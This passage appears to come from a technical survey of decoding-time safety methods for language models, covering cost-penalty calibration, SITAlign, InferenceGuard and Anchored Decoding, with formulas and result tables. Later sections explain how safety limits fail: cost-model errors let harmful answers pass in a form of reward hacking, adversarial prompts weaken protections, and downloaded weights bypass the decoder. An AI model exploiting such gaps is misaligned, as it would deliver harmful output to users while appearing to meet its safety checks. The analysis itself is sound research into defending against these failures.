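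### How a limit becomes a penalty

Let c(x, y) be a cost score, produced by a model trained to rate how harmful a response is. With a limit τ on the average cost, the steering problem is to maximize

E[ r(x, y) ] − (1/λ) KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[ c(x, y) ] ≤ τ

where the averages run over prompts as well as responses. The standard way to solve such a problem introduces a multiplier μ, which is never negative, and turns the limit into a penalty:

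E[ r(x, y) − μ c(x, y) ] − (1/λ) KL(π ‖ π_ref) + μτ

For a fixed μ, the last term is the same for every policy. What remains is the ordinary steering objective with r − μc as the reward, so the solution is a tilted policy:

π_μ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp( λ( r(x, y) − μ c(x, y) ) )

The multiplier μ is now the weight on the cost score, but the limit τ determines its value. Raising μ never raises the average cost, so the developer can start at zero and increase μ until the average cost falls to τ.

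Suppose the base model is equally likely to give a harmful answer with a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, or a safe answer with a reward of 1 and a cost of 0. At λ = 1 and μ = 0, the harmful answer has a probability of 0.73. Limiting the average cost to 0.2 requires a penalty of μ = 2.39. If another base model gave the harmful answer 90 per cent of the time, the same penalty would leave that answer's probability at 0.69, and meeting the limit would require μ = 4.58.

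Even when the limit holds, one answer in five is harmful, because the limit applies only to the average. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025), a paper on fine-tuning, uses a penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit. If rewards lie between 0 and R, a penalty weight of R/ε keeps the excess at or below ε. This limit, too, applies only to the average. Pandit and colleagues argue that limiting every response would make training brittle, because it would depend on the single worst violation.

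### Calibrating the penalty

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* applies this idea to decoding. The base model writes 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts, and the reward and cost models score them. A binary search then finds μ, and any decoding method can use r − μc as its reward. Real requests may differ from the calibration prompts, so the researchers recalculate μ on 10,000 random resamples of the prompts and use the 97.5th percentile of the results, which takes about two minutes.

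The paper proves that, with high probability, the estimated μ is close to the ideal one. The proof assumes that the calibration prompts come from the same distribution as later requests, that all scores are bounded, that some policy has an average cost strictly below the limit, and that the average cost responds strongly enough to changes in μ.

The error bound is very loose. Even if rewards, costs and μ never exceed 1 in size and λ = 1, using 20 responses per prompt adds about 345 to the bound on the error in average cost, although that error can't exceed 2. Reducing this contribution to 0.1 would take about 240 million responses per prompt. The evidence that the calibration is accurate therefore comes from experiments. The table shows the results for best-of-20 with Llama 3.2 3B.

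| Limit on average cost | Multiplier μ | Average cost reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | limit not achievable |

Best-of-20 met every achievable limit, but μ rose steeply near the lowest cost that the base model's responses allowed. Like Bradley-Terry rewards, these costs have no fixed zero, so it is hard to say how much harm a cost of −4 represents. The researchers chose limits of −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen based on each model's costs before steering.

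The theory describes the tilted policy over complete responses, which best-of-N only approximates. The researchers recommend setting N to at least the number of calibration responses per prompt, since a smaller N would make the calculated penalty too strong. For token-level methods such as ARGS, they call the calibrated penalty a heuristic and do not claim that it enforces the limit.

In tests with separate reward and cost models, best-of-20 produced highly harmful responses at μ = 0 and best balanced helpfulness and harmlessness at the calibrated value of 0.6. Raising μ to 2 made responses less helpful and only slightly more harmless. GPT-4o-mini, which seems to have judged general quality, gave similar ratings at all three settings, so it is unclear how much difference a user would notice.

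### Thresholds at every token

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) sets a limit at each token instead of across all prompts. Its method, SITAlign, follows Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, in which people pursue one goal as far as they can and accept "good enough" on the others. In a preliminary test, GPT-4 judged as harmless over 90 per cent of the responses that a reward model had scored −12 or higher on a scale from −36 to 0. The researchers conclude that harmlessness only needs to reach a threshold, but GPT-4 may still have judged up to a tenth of the responses above it harmful.

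Let Q₁ be the expected helpfulness of the finished response after choosing token v, and Q₂ its expected harmlessness. At each prefix, SITAlign looks for the next-token distribution π that maximizes

Σ_v π(v | prefix) Q₁(prefix, v) − (1/λ) D(π), subject to Σ_v π(v | prefix) Q₂(prefix, v) ≥ b

where D(π) is the KL divergence at that token and b is the threshold. It estimates Q₁ and Q₂ from an aligned model's completions, as Transfer Q\* does. As before, the multiplier becomes a weight, so the decoder samples in proportion to the base probability times exp(λ(Q₁ + μQ₂)).

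Searching for the exact μ at every token would be too slow, so SITAlign uses a quadratic approximation. With one threshold, an approximation around μ = 0 gives

μ = max{ 0, (b − m) / (λ s²) }

where m and s² are the mean and variance of Q₂ when the decoder steers only for helpfulness. Suppose two tokens are then equally likely, with Q₂ values of 0 and 1, and the threshold is 0.9. At λ = 1, the formula gives μ = 1.6, which raises the safer token's probability to only 0.83. Meeting the threshold would take μ = 2.2.

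The paper's theorems do not rule out such violations. One bounds how far the decoder falls short of the best policy if the correct multipliers are known, and the other bounds the additional loss from approximating them. Both bounds apply to the combined objective, where extra helpfulness can make up for missing the threshold, so a policy with a small loss may still miss it. At μ = 1, for example, a policy with a helpfulness of 3 that falls 2 points below the threshold scores the same as one with a helpfulness of 1 that exactly meets it, if their KL divergences are equal.

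On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, SITAlign won or tied on helpfulness 22.3 per cent more often than MOD did, as judged by GPT-4. MOD was more harmless, but SITAlign met the experiment's requirement, which was to win or tie against the baseline model on harmlessness half the time. That requirement is relative to the baseline and does not set an absolute safety level. Raising the threshold made responses slightly more harmless at first, but further increases reduced helpfulness with little effect on harmlessness.

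### A budget for every response

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, aim for a limit that holds for every response. Their method, InferenceGuard, gives each response a safety budget d and subtracts the cost of each token as the model writes it. Leaving out a small discount on later tokens, the remaining budget is

z_{t+1} = z_t − c_t, with z_0 = d

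If the budget is 10 and the text so far has used 9, a token that uses 2 more exceeds the budget. The ideal version of the method gives an infinite penalty to any response that exhausts its budget.

The central theorem is that if the best policy under this penalty has a finite expected loss, it stays within the budget "almost surely", meaning with probability one. This is because the expected loss would be infinite if a response with an infinite penalty had any positive probability.

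The theorem requires that some policy can always stay within the budget and that the decoder finds the best such policy. It also requires nonnegative costs, since a negative cost would restore part of the budget. The cost model in the experiments gives negative scores to text it classifies as safe, so this condition holds only if the budget ignores those scores.

The practical algorithm searches in blocks of 32 tokens:

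1. The base model writes 128 possible continuations of the current partial responses.
2. The search gives a large finite penalty to any continuation that exhausts the budget. An optional critic, a network with 0.7 billion parameters, predicts whether the finished response will stay within budget and how high its reward will be.
3. If no continuation is acceptable, the search tries once more and bans tokens that it has already tried at the same positions.
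4. It keeps the highest-scoring quarter and continues from there, even if the second attempt also failed.

This algorithm does not satisfy the theorem's conditions because it samples only some of the possible responses and uses a finite penalty, which extra reward can outweigh. If the penalty is 100 points, a policy that breaks the limit 1 per cent of the time loses 1 point on average, so it still scores higher than a policy that never breaks the limit if its average reward before the penalty is more than 1 point higher.

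The table compares InferenceGuard with other methods on Alpaca 7B, which had no safety training, and Beaver 7B, which did. "Penalty" is a fixed weight on the cost, and "budget" is InferenceGuard's limit. Best-of-N used 500 responses for Alpaca and 200 for Beaver, while beam search used 256 continuations for Alpaca and 128 for Beaver.

| Method | Alpaca: reward | Within budget | Seconds | Beaver: reward | Within budget | Seconds |
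|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 6.15 | 29.5% | 1.1 | 5.83 | 75.9% | 1.2 |
| Best-of-N, penalty | 6.04 | 52.2% | 145 | 6.61 | 85.8% | 58 |
| Best-of-N, budget | 7.78 | 65.7% | 145 | 9.01 | 97.8% | 58 |
| Beam search, budget | 8.69 | 61.8% | 82 | 10.31 | 97.4% | 39 |
| ARGS with cost model | 0.19 | 81.6% | 78 | 0.01 | 98.4% | 90 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 6.81 | 91.0% | 71 | 10.27 | 100% | 39 |

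In the best-of-N results for Alpaca, the fixed penalty produced a lower average cost than the budget (−1.27 against 0.42), but fewer responses stayed within the budget. The type of limit matters because the average cost can be low even when many responses exceed the limit.

With Beaver, InferenceGuard met the limit every time and had almost the same reward as beam search with a budget. With Alpaca, it kept many more responses within the limit than beam search did, but its reward was 1.88 points lower, and 9 per cent of responses still broke the limit. Beaver's perfect score doesn't show that the probability of meeting the limit is one. If the test used all 3,400 prompts, finding no failures is consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about one in 1,100.

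ARGS kept most responses within budget but earned almost no reward. Ji and colleagues explain that most of its answers were very short. They also found the budget ineffective for methods that commit to one token at a time, because it doesn't affect decoding until it runs out, and by then the decoder cannot change earlier tokens.

### When the cost model is wrong

All three methods define harm by a learned model's scores, so their limits cannot correct that model's errors. InferenceGuard used the same cost model for the search and the final evaluation. Its 100 per cent result means that the cost model scored every response within budget, not that people would judge every response safe.

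The cost model came from the Safe-RLHF project, whose approach Pandit and colleagues criticize. In their example, a Safe-RLHF cost model scored a refusal as unsafe, apparently because it contained the words "dangerous" and "unethical". They warn that harmful text without such words can also go undetected.

They trace another error to the training data for Safe-RLHF's cost model, which combines labels that mark responses as safe or unsafe with comparisons of which response is more harmful. Five responses supply five labels but ten comparisons, and the comparisons can cause the model to score the more harmful of two safe responses as unsafe. Their own cost model, trained only on labels, agreed with human judgments about 92 per cent of the time.

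Searching over many candidates can magnify a small error rate in the cost model. Suppose half of the base model's responses to a request are harmful and the cost model wrongly passes 5 per cent of those. Among 20 candidates, the chance that at least one harmful response passes is about 40 per cent. If the reward model scores harmful responses higher because they answer the request more fully, the decoder returns a harmful response whenever one passes, or about 40 per cent of the time. This is a form of reward hacking that the cost limit does not prevent.

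Errors can also affect the decision about when to steer. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (Shen, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses a small safety-trained model as a guide, with no formal limit on harm. The base model first rates the risk of the prompt from 0 to 10. During generation, the decoder adds up the disagreement between the two models and, when the total passes a threshold, mixes in the guide's probabilities. The guide's weight is 0.9 if the risk rating is above 5 and 0.1 otherwise.

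If the base model gives a harmful token a probability of 0.8 and the guide gives it 0.1, the mixture gives it 0.17 at the higher guide weight but 0.73 at the lower one. A dangerous prompt that the base model rates as harmless gets the lower weight, and therefore little protection. Shen and colleagues note that using a high weight for every prompt could make responses worse.

*Anchored Decoding* (2026) avoids a learned cost score. It aims to reduce the risk of reproducing copyrighted text by limiting how far the output can move from a second model, π_safe, that the developer trusts. For every response y, the steered policy π satisfies

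log( π(y | x) / π_safe(y | x) ) ≤ K

At each token, the decoder finds the largest logarithm of this ratio over the vocabulary and subtracts it from an allowance that grows as the response gets longer. Any unused allowance carries over to later tokens. With K = 5, no response can be more than 148 times as likely as under the trusted model, so a passage that the trusted model would produce with a probability of one in a billion has a probability below one in six million under the decoder.

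This limit holds for every response, but it weakens as the total allowance grows. At 0.1 nats per token, a 200-token response has a total allowance of K = 20, so it can be up to 485 million times as likely as under the trusted model. The guarantee also depends on the trusted model being safe.

### Adversarial prompts and control of the decoder

Most of these tests did not involve users trying to defeat the safety measures, and Ji and colleagues leave such attacks to future work. Huang and colleagues ran a small test of DeAL with adversarial versions of malicious questions. Without added protection, 17 per cent of responses were harmless. Safety instructions in the prompt raised this to 20 per cent, and DeAL with its harmlessness reward raised it to 73 per cent.

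Without the attack, the figures were 63 per cent for safety instructions and 100 per cent for DeAL, so the attack removed most of the instructions' benefit but only part of DeAL's. If the sample was again 30 responses, the difference between 17 and 20 per cent is one response.

Huang and colleagues call the test preliminary and the threat weak. They also knew that every question was malicious, so they could use the harmlessness reward alone, even though it makes responses less helpful. A public service would need a reward that works for both malicious and ordinary requests.

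Decoding-time steering protects users only while the model's operator uses it. A company that hosts a model can apply the same decoder to every request, but it cannot make people who download the weights use that decoder. Huang and colleagues warn that control over decoding can also weaken the safety behavior a model learned in training.
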